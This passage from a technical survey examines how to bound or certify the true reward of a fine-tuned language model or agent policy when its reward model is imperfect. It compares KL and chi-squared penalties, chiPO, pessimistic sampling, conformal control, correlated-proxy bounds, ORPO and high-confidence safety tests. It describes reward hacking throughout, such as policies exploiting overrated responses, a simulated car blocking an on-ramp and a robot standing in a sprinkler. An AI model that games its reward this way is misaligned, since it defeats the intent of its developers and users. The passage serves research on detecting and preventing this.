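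Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which the log may not show which of two rare responses is good. The base policy gives a decent response, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each rare response once in 20,000 times; one is worth 1 and the other 0. All other responses are worth 0. A log of 10,000 pairs of responses has about a 14% chance of containing neither rare response, and the fitted reward model may then score the worthless one above the good one. If it does, a policy trained with the KL penalty alone, at β = 0.05, gives the worthless response 69% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.16. Adding the χ² penalty cuts the 69% to 0.05% and keeps the average true reward at almost 0.5.

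Doubling β would make the KL penalty work in this example, but the developer could not tell that from the log. Huang, Zhan and colleagues use a more complex construction to show that direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular training method built on the KL penalty, can fail at every β.

Zhao and colleagues qualify this verdict. They measure success by true reward minus the KL penalty. Before optimising, their algorithm fits a reward model by least squares, then makes it pessimistic by lowering each response's score more when the logs determine that score less precisely. With that correction, single-policy concentrability is enough under the KL penalty, and halving the shortfall takes about twice the data instead of four times. For penalties with more curvature than KL, such as χ², they reach the same rate with no pessimistic correction and no condition on coverage.

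Penalized reward is useful for a release decision because the base policy incurs no penalty, so a policy that scores close to the best on this measure cannot have a true reward much below the base policy's. But with a KL penalty, the amount of data needed grows with the best policy's worst-case probability ratio to the base policy, which can be as large as e^(1/β) when rewards run from 0 to 1. A KL penalty can therefore work if pessimism comes from another source, but the data requirement can rise steeply as β falls.

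Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, extend the comparison to training that keeps collecting new preferences. They prove that, for a wide family of penalties, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T rounds. The constant in their bounds is smaller for a mixture of χ² and KL than for KL alone, and results from a simulation with ten possible responses were consistent with this. This adds little to the case for χ², because they measure each shortfall against the optimum for its own penalty, so a smaller shortfall need not mean a higher true reward.

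### χPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues turn the argument into a training method, χ²-preference optimisation or χPO, which changes one line of DPO. DPO trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. It treats β log w as the reward that the policy implicitly assigns to a response, and adjusts the policy so that preferred responses get a higher implicit reward than rejected ones. χPO replaces log w with

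w + log w

and clips very large differences between the two responses. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that the data call for an implicit reward of 1. DPO has to raise the weight until log w = 10, which means a weight of about 22,000. χPO needs w + log w = 10, which it reaches at a weight of about 8. The logarithm stays in the formula because a pure χ² penalty can drive probabilities to zero, and the link between policy and implicit reward then breaks down.

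With a well-chosen β, χPO's shortfall from any rival policy is at most of the order of

√(C × log(|Π|/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here C belongs to the rival, n is the number of preference pairs, and |Π| is the number of policies that training could produce. This is single-policy concentrability. The full bound also contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. That factor is about 7 when R is 1 and about 22,000 when R is 5. It arises because people nearly always choose a far better response over a far worse one, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is. The best β depends on the rival's C, and Huang, Zhan and colleagues know of no way to find the ideal value from data.

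The guarantee also assumes that one underlying score explains people's preferences. Where preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, single-policy concentrability is provably not enough. The proof constructs two cases, and any method falls short by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however many preference pairs it has.

Even where this guarantee holds, it describes a training method and cannot replace a certificate. It compares the trained policy with other policies, up to constants that nobody has worked out, and does not give a number for the particular model awaiting release.

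Huang, Zhan and colleagues tested χPO on TL;DR, a standard summarisation task, using a model with one billion parameters. GPT-4o judged whether each trained model's summaries beat a baseline's. The table gives average win rates over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
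| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual DPO setting, β = 0.05 and one epoch, DPO and χPO perform equally well within the margin of error. χPO does better when training runs longer or the penalty is weaker, partly because its penalty is stricter for the same β. Its models did stay closer to the base policy in KL divergence. The experiment therefore shows that χPO is less sensitive to a badly chosen setting, although four epochs at β = 0.05 hurt it too. It does not show that χPO produces a better model than well-tuned DPO.

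### Choosing among responses

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N selection, the system draws N responses from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score. This makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the base policy, so C is at most N and the average error is at most √(N × ε²). Increasing N tends to add good responses to choose from, but also more responses that the reward model overrates.

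On the toy prompt, best-of-N raises the true reward from 0.455 to 0.55 at N = 8. At N = 100, the samples include response C 63% of the time, and the true reward falls to 0.28 while the average score rises to 0.79. Beyond N = 1,000, the system returns response C almost every time.

Huang, Block and colleagues prove that this trade-off reduces accuracy even when N is ideal. As the reward model's root-mean-square error ε falls, the shortfall of best-of-N shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while that of the best possible method shrinks in proportion to ε. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.001 gives a shortfall of 0.01 for best-of-N and 0.001 for the best possible method. Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible only if the worst-case ratio of the policy it has to match is small.

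Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, samples from the χ²-penalised policy without training it:

1. Draw N responses from the base policy and score them. Find the λ for which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over these responses is 1.
2. Go through base responses one at a time. Accept each with a probability proportional to max(0, (score − λ)/β), scaled so that it never exceeds 1.
3. Return the first response accepted. If none of N responses passes, return one more draw from the base policy.

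With β = 0.1 on the toy prompt and rewards of at most 1, the method accepts response A with probability 0.06, B with 0.37 and C with 0.84. It needs about six draws on average. The resulting policy is the one in the χ² row of the earlier table, with a true reward of 0.52, and increasing N only brings the output closer to that policy. Best-of-N with N = 8 does slightly better, but a developer who doesn't know which N maximizes the true reward risks choosing one that is much too large.

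The method generally needs a number of draws roughly proportional to 1/β, while sampling from the KL-penalised policy in the same way can take a number that grows like e^(1/β). With the right β, the shortfall is of order √(C × ε²), which matches the lower bound for any method up to a constant factor. Choosing that β again requires knowing C and ε².

The experiments used mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models. On GSM8K (school mathematics problems), with the weakest reward model and N = 8,192, best-of-N was 5.6% less accurate than the base model, Phi-3-Mini, while inference-time pessimism was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, both methods gained about 12 to 13%. Across all the tasks, many of the differences were within the margin of error. The setup also gave pessimism an advantage, since Huang, Block and colleagues picked its best β but fixed N for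 best-of-N. They expected small differences on these tasks because, when answers are either right or wrong, the average and worst-case coefficients of the best policy are equal, and the theory predicts that a well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

Pessimistic selection thus helps most when the reward model is poor. A later section discusses coverage and the separate question of whether we can predict from a log how best-of-N will perform.

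### Letting safe data set the limit

The methods so far require the developer to choose β, which has no obvious connection to how much harm the developer is willing to accept. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) let the developer set a tolerance for harm directly, such as bad responses at most 5% of the time. The developer also supplies labelled responses from a safe policy that already meets this tolerance, and the method calculates how far the new policy may depart from the safe one.

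It limits the new policy by capping its importance weights. For a cap m, the capped policy gives each response a probability proportional to

min(π(y | x), m × π₀(y | x))

As the cap rises from very small to very large, the capped policy changes from the safe policy to the unmodified new policy. The method starts from the smallest cap and works upwards. At each step it reweights the labelled responses to estimate how often the capped policy would do harm, then adds a worst-case allowance for the next, unseen response. It stops when the resulting estimate exceeds the tolerance and keeps the last cap that met it.

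Suppose response C in the toy case is harmful, and the new policy gives it half the time. Capping the weight at 2.6 reduces this to 5%. The capped policy's true reward is 0.50, higher than the base policy's 0.455 and the new policy's 0.31. With 1,000 labelled responses, the allowance for the unseen response adds only about half a percentage point. A system can produce the capped policy's output by drawing responses from the new policy and rejecting those whose weight is too high, which here discards about half of all draws.

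Conformal policy control clearly improves on a test that can only pass or fail. When the clipped bound of the previous section would return "No Solution Found", this method returns a more conservative version of the new policy. It also estimates harm from true labels on old responses, so a flawed reward model cannot corrupt that estimate, though it can make the new policy less useful than it could have been.

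But the guarantee is weaker than a certificate. Prinster and colleagues prove that the harm rate, averaged over the data sets the developer might have collected, is at most the tolerance plus a term that depends on how much one record can change the cap. A certificate would limit the chance that the data set actually collected has let a harmful policy through. The proof also assumes that prompts do not change and that the method uses exact weights. After several rounds of updating, exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations.

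In the test closest to language models, a model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols that had to satisfy a hidden feasibility rule, as a stand-in for protein design. Over 80% of its proposals soon broke the rule without control, whereas the violation rate followed the chosen tolerance when control was applied. Tolerances somewhat above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. This supports the claim that caution need not reduce performance, but tolerances that loose would be useless for a chatbot. Nobody has yet shown how much of a large model's fine-tuning would remain under a cap on whole-response weights.

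### Does caution backfire later?

Developers often fine-tune a model cautiously on existing data and then train it further against a reward model on fresh responses. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report that more caution in the first stage led to more reward hacking in the second. They trained Qwen3-14B with DPO at three values of β, where a higher value holds the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version against the average score of three smaller reward models while tracking its accuracy on GSM8K.

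They measure damage by dividing the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracting the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and summing the positive differences over training. The damage was 31.1 at β = 0.31, 43.0 at β = 1.0 and 145.8 at β = 2.38. They attribute the increase to the policy becoming less varied at high β, which pushes its responses into regions where the reward models disagree and are easy to exploit.

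The evidence for this is thin. Three results fall into increasing order by chance one time in six, and Sahoo and colleagues report no repeated runs. The measure is also unstable. In the low-β run, the difference between the ratios swung to about minus three million, which can happen only if a starting value was almost zero. The damage total counts such negative stretches as zero damage. The same β also set the strength of the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of early caution from that of later caution.

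The evidence does not support the proposed mechanism either. Before the second stage, the entropy of the policies' output, a measure of its variety, was almost identical at all three settings, at 0.81 to 0.82. The proof meant to show that entropy falls as β rises actually shows that it increases. The high-β policy's responses were closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' responses were, although the reward models disagreed about them slightly more.

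A sound version of the result would not contradict Huang, Zhan and colleagues either. The experiment varied β in DPO, and they regard DPO's KL penalty as too weak to count as pessimism. Their inequality concerns the policy that a developer finally releases and the responses on which the reward model's error was small. If a second stage trains the policy further under a different reward model, caution in the first stage limits neither the final policy nor the set of responses that matters. A developer who trains in two stages therefore has to measure C again for the final policy, against the responses used to check the second reward model.

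## A bound on true reward from correlation and chi-squared distance

The previous section's error-transfer inequality uses the reward model's mean squared error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead use the correlation between the score and the true reward to prove a bound on how much the true reward changes.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward, written ρ, is positive on the base policy's behaviour. This condition excludes the true reward with its sign reversed. Optimising that reward would also lower true reward, but nobody would have taken it for a proxy. The two rewards can still differ by any amount on responses the base policy almost never gives, which is where reward hacking happens. An earlier definition, by Skalse and colleagues in 2022, was so strict that a proxy counted as unhackable only if it matched the true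 reward up to scaling.

A correlated proxy is hackable if maximising it leads to reward hacking. The toy reward model is a hackable correlated proxy, since ρ is about 0.68 and the policy with the highest score always gives response C.

A reward model that fits the base responses well is always a correlated proxy. If its mean squared error on those responses is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, with ε below 1, then ρ is at least 1 − ε. The toy reward model's error is small, but it is 68% of the true reward's variance on base responses, so the bound only guarantees a correlation of at least 0.32.

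### The theorem and its proof

Let S be the score in standard units, meaning the score minus its average under the base policy, divided by its standard deviation there. Let T be the true reward in standard units, defined in the same way. Then E_π[S] is the new policy's gain in score and E_π[T] is its gain in true reward, both in standard deviations. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues states that

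E_π[T] ≥ (1/ρ) × (E_π[S] − √((1 − ρ²)χ²))

provided that the base policy gives some probability to every response the new policy can produce. The proof takes five steps:

1. Let D = S − ρT. Both S and T average zero under the base policy, so D does too.
2. Reweighting therefore gives E_π[D] = E_π₀[wD] = E_π₀[(w − 1)D].
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(E_π₀[(w − 1)²] × E_π₀[D²]). The first factor is χ².
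4. Under the base policy, S and T each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ. The second factor is therefore 1 + ρ² − 2ρ² = 1 − ρ².
5. Hence E_π[S] − ρE_π[T] ≤ √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and solving for E_π[T] gives the theorem.

### Using the theorem as a certificate

If the right-hand side is positive, the new policy has a higher true reward than the base policy. For the toy policy, the score rises by 0.247, or 2.45 standard deviations. The penalty is √(0.541 × 24.4) ≈ 3.63. The lower bound on the change in true reward is therefore (2.45 − 3.63)/0.68 ≈ −1.74 standard deviations, or about −0.17. The actual change is −0.145, so the test is correct not to certify the new policy. The table adds three other policies for the same prompt.

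| Policy | χ² | Change in score | Guaranteed change in true reward | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always response B | 2.4 | +0.137 | +0.030 | +0.145 |
| 92% B, 8% C | 2.6 | +0.161 | +0.061 | +0.105 |
| New policy | 24.4 | +0.247 | −0.169 | −0.145 |
| Always response C | 99 | +0.437 | −0.428 | −0.355 |

Of the four policies, the test certifies only the two that improve on the base policy. These include the policy that always gives response B, which the error-transfer inequality narrowly failed to certify.

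A policy's gain in true reward is the covariance between its importance weights and the true reward on base responses. The weights may correlate with the scores, and the scores with the true rewards, even when the weights and the true rewards are uncorrelated. This cannot happen if the squares of the two known correlations add up to more than 1, and the theorem certifies a policy in exactly those cases. The new policy's weights have a correlation of 0.50 with the scores, which gives a square of 0.25. The squared correlation between the scores and the true rewards is 0.46, so the sum is 0.71 and the theorem does not certify the policy.

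The policy that gives B 92% of the time has weights that increase linearly with the score. Their correlation with the scores is therefore 1, so any policy with such weights passes whenever ρ is positive. A χ² penalty favours weights of this form, which is another reason to prefer it to a KL penalty.

When there are many prompts, a good policy may be impossible to certify. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any ρ between 0 and 1, there are cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy is guaranteed to improve the true reward. For ρ = 0.5, their example amounts to two prompts. Two thirds of users send the first, to which the base policy gives a good response half the time and a bad one half the time. The good response has a true reward of 1 and a score of 1, and the bad one has a true reward of −1 and a score of 0. The other users send the second prompt, which has only one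 possible response, with a true reward of 0 and a score of −1. A policy that always gives the good response to the first prompt raises the average true reward from 0 to 0.67, but the theorem guarantees only that the average falls by no more than 0.49.

This happens because much of the variation in scores is between the two prompts, and a policy cannot change which prompts users send. A developer can remove this variation by subtracting from each reward the base policy's average for that prompt. The gains stay the same, but in this example the correlation rises from 0.5 to 1 and the guaranteed change rises to 0.67, the actual gain. Subtracting the averages requires people to judge several base responses to each prompt. It can also lower the correlation if the two rewards agreed mainly because both were high on easy prompts.

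### What the developer has to know

The test needs four quantities, and an error in any of them can produce a false certificate.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | Dangerous error |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation ρ | Human judgements of base responses | Too high |
| χ² | Both models' probabilities | Too low |
| Gain in average score | Reweighted logs, or scored responses from the new policy | Too high |
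| Standard deviation of the score | Scores of logged responses | Too low |

The standard deviation of the true reward also comes from the human judgements, but it affects only the size of the guaranteed change, not its sign. A valid certificate would use a conservative confidence limit for each of the four quantities and divide δ among these limits.

A cautious limit for ρ is a low one. The factor 1/ρ makes it look as if a weaker correlation gave a larger gain, but Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed gain is at most

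√χ² × (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ

standard deviations. This ceiling falls as ρ falls, and for small ρ it is about √χ² × ρ/2.

The correlation is the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on responses that rarely appear in the sample. If a sample of judged responses to the toy prompt misses response C, the score and the true reward agree on every sampled response, so the estimated correlation is 1 and the penalty is zero. The test would then certify that the new policy raises true reward by about 0.25, when the policy actually lowers it by 0.145.

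*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) suggests using Fisher's standard formula to compute a confidence interval for the estimated correlation. With 1,000 judged responses, of which ten are copies of response C, the formula gives a 95% interval of 0.64 to 0.71. But about 95% of such samples contain between 5 and 16 copies, and the estimate ranges from 0.82 with 5 copies to 0.53 with 16. The interval is far too narrow because the formula assumes that both rewards follow a bell curve.

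The toy policy would still pass in only about 1% of samples of 1,000, because passing requires an estimated correlation above 0.87. But if the base policy gave response C once in 10,000 times, 90% of samples of 1,000 would not include it.

Rare responses also distort estimates of χ². A log of 100 responses without a copy of response C gives an estimate of about −0.6, although χ² cannot be negative. An easier way to estimate χ² is to generate responses with the new policy and subtract 1 from their average weight. Half of the toy policy's responses are copies of C, so a few dozen are enough, and nobody has to judge them. A later section discusses whether χ² is small enough for the test to be useful on long responses.

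### Behaviour over many steps

A chatbot's response to a single prompt is one action in this framework. Many other systems take a long series of actions, each of which changes the situation for the next. For these, Laidlaw and colleagues state the theorem in terms of occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the share of time it spends in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less:

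μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × E_π[Σ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a}]

Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, t is the step, and the last term is 1 when the policy is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise. The policy's average reward is the average of the reward over this distribution, so the proof above works unchanged if the weight w is the ratio of the two policies' occupancy measures.

Standard fine-tuning penalises the distance between the two policies' action probabilities instead. Over many steps, a small change in those probabilities can lead to very different states. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, one policy chose insulin doses close to the base policy's but usually slightly smaller, and the patient's typical glucose levels ended up far outside the healthy range.

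Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalties on average action-level distance cannot guarantee an improvement for any of the usual divergences. Their proof uses a system that can slip from a good state into a bad one, from which it never returns. With γ = 0.99, the base policy slips with probability 1% at each step and the new policy with probability 2%. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is only 0.004 nats per step, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from one half to two thirds. As γ approaches 1, the divergence per step shrinks towards zero while this shift remains.

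For a chatbot that answers one prompt, the two kinds of distance are equal because the policy does not influence the prompt. For KL divergence, they are equal even if each token counts as a separate action, as long as the developer sums the divergence over tokens. This is because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equality no longer holds when a model uses tools or talks with a user over several turns, since the replies it gets are partly random.

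### Training with an occupancy penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues also turned the theorem into a training method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). It maximises the average score minus λ√χ². The theorem sets λ to √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the score. Occupancy measures have no simple formula, so the method trains a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the base policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator would output the logarithm of the importance weight.

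They compared penalties in five settings:

- **Traffic:** the proxy rewards average speed. Without a penalty, a self-driving car stopped on a highway on-ramp for good, so that cars already on the highway could keep moving fast.
- **Pandemic:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy leaves out their political cost.
- **Glucose:** the policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
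- **Language model:** a model with 1.4 billion parameters trains against a small reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward.
- **Gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs at the best penalty strength, with higher values better.

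| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
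| χ² on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| On the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty led to reward hacking in every setting. Occupancy penalties outperformed action penalties in all four simulators, by a wide margin for glucose and the gridworld.

For the language model, χ² beats KL by 0.13, less than the spread of 0.27 between the KL runs. Reliability is a better argument for χ². When GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models with the base model, the χ² models won 52% to 54% of the time, while the KL models won 12% to 54% because one run ended in reward hacking. The χ² penalty also improved on the base policy at five of the nine strengths tried, and the KL penalty at only two.

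These results support χ² as a penalty but do not test the theorem as a certificate. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which a developer could not do. In three of the four simulators, the best λ for the occupancy χ² penalty was 0.2 standard deviations of the score, a value the theorem gives only for a correlation of 0.98.

In the glucose simulator, the policy trained with the strongest χ² penalty on occupancy had a true reward of −113.3 thousand, far below the base policy's −72.6 thousand. The theorem rules this out for a policy that exactly maximises the penalised score, so either the discriminator must have been inaccurate or the optimisation must have missed the maximum. To keep training stable, the method caps the discriminator's effect on the reward and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when it estimates χ². Dropping the largest weights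 lowers the estimate, so a certificate could not use it.

Staying close to the base policy also helps little if the base policy is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tried the best of these penalties in the same four simulators. They thought the base policies were too weak for any of the penalties to work well. Their method instead repairs the proxy. It repeatedly trains a policy on the current proxy, collects preferences between that policy's behaviour and the base policy's, and learns a correction that mainly lowers the reward of overrated behaviour. It did better than the penalties in all four simulators, although the preferences were simulated from the true reward. It also needs judgements of the new policy's behaviour, which can't be obtained from logs.

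### The worst case over all correlated rewards

Theorem 5.1 gives a valid lower bound, but not always the highest one. Liu and colleagues work out the exact worst case over every possible true reward that has correlation ρ with the score, and train the policy to make that worst case as good as possible. They use Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter route. Any such true reward, in standard units, can be split as

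T = ρS + √(1 − ρ²) U

where U has average 0 and variance 1 under the base policy and no correlation with the score. The only unknown part of the gain in true reward is E_π[U]. The weights vary by χ² in total, and E_π[S]² of that variation follows the score. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, E_π[U] can therefore be no lower than −√(χ² − E_π[S]²), and the worst case is

ρE_π[S] − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − E_π[S]²)

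For the toy policy this comes to −0.145, compared with −0.169 from Theorem 5.1, and it equals the actual change. They match because only two sets of true rewards for the three responses have the required average, spread and correlation. One is the actual set, and the other would give response C a true reward of 1.38.

The exact worst case is positive if and only if the bound in Theorem 5.1 is positive, so using the exact worst case as a pass-or-fail test of improvement certifies no additional policies. It does give a developer a more accurate figure for the possible loss or gain, and a different target for training.

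Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in the same five settings. The worst cases in the table are in standard deviations of true reward relative to the base policy.

| Setting | Assumed ρ | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, base | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
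| Pandemic | 0.7 | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | 0.9 | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Language model | 0.4 | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |
| Gridworld | 0.4 | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |

The max-min method improved the worst case in all five settings but lowered true reward in three of them. Part of the improvement came from training the discriminator for longer. When ORPO got the same extra training, its worst case in the glucose simulator improved from −27.5 to −8.8, but in traffic it only reached −13,500.

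Every worst case in the table is negative, so the test would certify none of these ten policies at the assumed correlations, although nine of them had improved on the base policy. The test seems too strict to certify most good policies, at least with correlations this low.

The correlations were also assumptions. Liu and colleagues tried a range of values for ρ in training and kept the one that gave the best worst case. This is reasonable for training, but a developer who chose ρ this way for a certificate would be choosing the assumption that made the guarantee look best.

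Extra knowledge about the true reward can make the guarantee positive. A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, with unknown, nonnegative weights. With the proxy's features, the worst case for its policies was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic simulator. But these guarantees relied on the wrong list of features, because the true rewards depended on commute time and political cost, which were missing from the proxy. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features instead, the worst cases were −0.12 and −0.17.

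All these worst cases leave out behaviour that the base policy never showed. In the gridworld, the ORPO policy spent 0.025% of its time on such behaviour and the max-min policy 0.001%. The discriminator found none in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but Liu and colleagues suspect it may have missed rare events. Even a small share of unseen behaviour makes the worst case arbitrarily bad unless the developer knows the lowest possible reward.

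## The case for sampling the new policy instead

Testing the new policy directly avoids the problem of unseen behaviour, because each response appears in the sample about as often as the policy gives it. Half of the toy policy's responses are copies of response C, so 200 direct samples contain about 100 copies, as many as 10,000 logged base responses. If the sample averages equal their expected values, Student's t gives a 95% lower bound of 0.69 on the average score from those 200 samples, compared with the clipped bound of 0.55 from 10,000 logged responses. The t bound is approximate, but Hoeffding's inequality, which is exact, still gives 0.63 because there are no weights to widen the range.

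Generating and scoring 200 responses takes very little compute, but trustworthy judgements are scarce, as are real environments for agents to act in. It therefore makes sense to have people judge the new policy's responses. In the toy case, 20 of these judgements would be enough to stop the release, since they give an average true reward of about 0.31 with a 95% upper limit of about 0.40, below the base policy's 0.455. If people judged 20 of the base policy's responses instead, there would be an 82% chance that none of them was response C.

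### A safety test on the trained model

Chittepu and colleagues build direct sampling into a training method, high-confidence safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (HC-RLHF). Their training data carry two labels for each pair of responses, one for the more helpful response and one for the more harmful. A reward model learns from the first label and a cost model from the second. The cost model assumes that people call response y more harmful than y′ with probability

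1 / (1 + e^(cost(y′) − cost(y)))

The method then has four steps:

1. Split the prompts into a training set and a test set.
2. Train the policy to maximise the average reward minus a KL penalty, on the condition that the average cost plus K standard deviations is at most τ, the developer's limit on harm.
3. Have the trained policy answer the m test prompts, score the answers with the cost model, and compute U = average cost + t × s/√m. Here s is the standard deviation of the costs and t is the 1 − δ quantile of Student's distribution.
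4. Return the policy if U is at most τ. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The factor K makes training stricter than the test. Training compares many versions of the policy on the same prompts, so the chosen version tends to look safer than it is. Chittepu and colleagues set K to 4t/√B + 2t/√m, where B is the number of prompts in a training batch. If δ is 0.1, a batch has 64 prompts and the test set has 4,000, training requires an average cost 0.69 standard deviations below the limit, while the test requires only 0.02. Nearly all of this difference comes from the small batch size.

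HC-RLHF guarantees a probability of at most δ that it returns a policy whose average cost exceeds τ. An unsafe policy can pass only if the upper bound U falls below the policy's actual average cost, and if the bound is valid, this happens with probability at most δ. HC-RLHF keeps the test prompts out of training, as in the data splitting of Thomas and colleagues, so the bound is valid for whichever policy training produces.

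The proof assumes that the estimates follow a normal distribution. With thousands of test prompts, the average cost is usually close to normally distributed, however the individual costs are distributed, but a few very rare responses with very high costs can make the approximation inaccurate. Chittepu and colleagues also give a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range for the costs. Both versions assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as the test set.

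The HC-RLHF paper trains Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B and compares the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost during training but has no inflated bound or final test. The cost model rated 97% to 99% of the HC-RLHF models' responses safe. When both methods gave safe responses, the reward model scored HC-RLHF's higher 70% of the time for Llama and 92% for Qwen2.5.

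GPT-4 separately judged the Llama models. On 100 unseen prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful 55 times and Safe RLHF's 30 times. For harmlessness, the count was 46 to 29. On 83 prompts about crime, privacy and similar dangers, HC-RLHF won 23 comparisons (28%) and lost 14 (17%), a difference that could be due to chance.

To check the guarantee, Chittepu and colleagues ran the method 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with 1,000 training examples and δ = 0.1. It never returned an unsafe model. If the failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 runs without a failure would be about 4%, so the result supports the guarantee. But every candidate passed the test and was safe, so the runs never tested an unsafe model.

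A second experiment on Llama tightened the limit from 0 to −12 in steps, with one training run per step. Safe RLHF exceeded the limit at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met it every time. This suggests that using the inflated bound during training helps the policy meet the limit.

HC-RLHF treats the cost model's scores as the true costs, so any errors in the scores carry over to its guarantee. Its limit of zero is also arbitrary, because the cost model learns only from differences between responses. Adding 5 to every cost would fit the training data equally well. Safe RLHF includes extra terms that push the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, so that zero separates the two, but HC-RLHF omits these terms. Before using such a test, a developer would have to determine from human judgements what average cost corresponds to an acceptable amount of harm.

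### Correcting scores with a few human labels

Human judgements can also correct the scores directly. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines many scored responses from the new policy with a small number of judged ones:

estimate = average score of the new responses + average of (true reward − score) over the judged responses

If the judged responses come from the new policy, this estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the reward model is, and standard methods give a confidence bound around it. For the toy policy, the estimate is 0.71 − 0.40 = 0.31.

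A developer who has judgements only of base responses instead gets an estimate of 0.702, more than twice the true reward, because the reward model overrates base responses by just 0.008 on average. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) proves that the bias in this estimate always equals the difference between the reward model's average errors on the two policies' responses, so judging more base responses does not reduce it.

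PPI is also less useful when the reward model is poor. With 200 judged responses from the toy policy, the plain average of the human judgements has a standard error of 0.016. Adding the reward model's scores raises it to 0.028, because its errors on the new responses vary more than the true rewards do. A developer who suspects reward hacking may do better to ignore the scores and average the human judgements.

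The doubly robust estimator tries to repair PPI's bias by weighting each correction:

estimate = average score of the new responses + (1/n) Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

where rᵢ is the true reward of the i-th judged base response, sᵢ is its score and wᵢ is its importance weight. The name comes from the fact that the estimate is correct on average if either the weights or the scores are correct. Bhargava and colleagues tried several estimators on simulated problems with seven possible responses per prompt. Doubly robust ones had the lowest errors when their reward model had the right form.

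Reward hacking produces the opposite situation, with large errors on the responses that have large weights. With 1,000 judged base responses to the toy prompt, the doubly robust estimate has a standard error of 0.13, compared with 0.017 for plain reweighting, which uses the true rewards and no scores. Each copy of response C has a weight of 50, which multiplies an error of 0.8 in the doubly robust formula but a true reward of 0.1 in plain reweighting.

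Long responses cause another problem. Xiang and colleagues show that if most logs have an average weight near zero, the correction term nearly disappears and the estimate ends up close to the uncorrected score. The occasional log with an enormous weight then makes the variance very large. Computing the weights also requires both models' probabilities, which outside users often cannot get through a company's interface.

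### Matching responses by meaning

OTROPE, Xiang and colleagues' own method, replaces importance weights with weights based on similarity of meaning. It works as follows:

1. Score all the responses, old and new, with a language model or a panel of them.
2. Turn each prompt and response into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together.
3. Find weights for the judged base responses that make their distribution as close as possible to that of the new responses. The measure of closeness comes from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another.
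4. Compute the estimate:

(1/N) Σ s(new response j) + Σ wᵢ (rᵢ − sᵢ)

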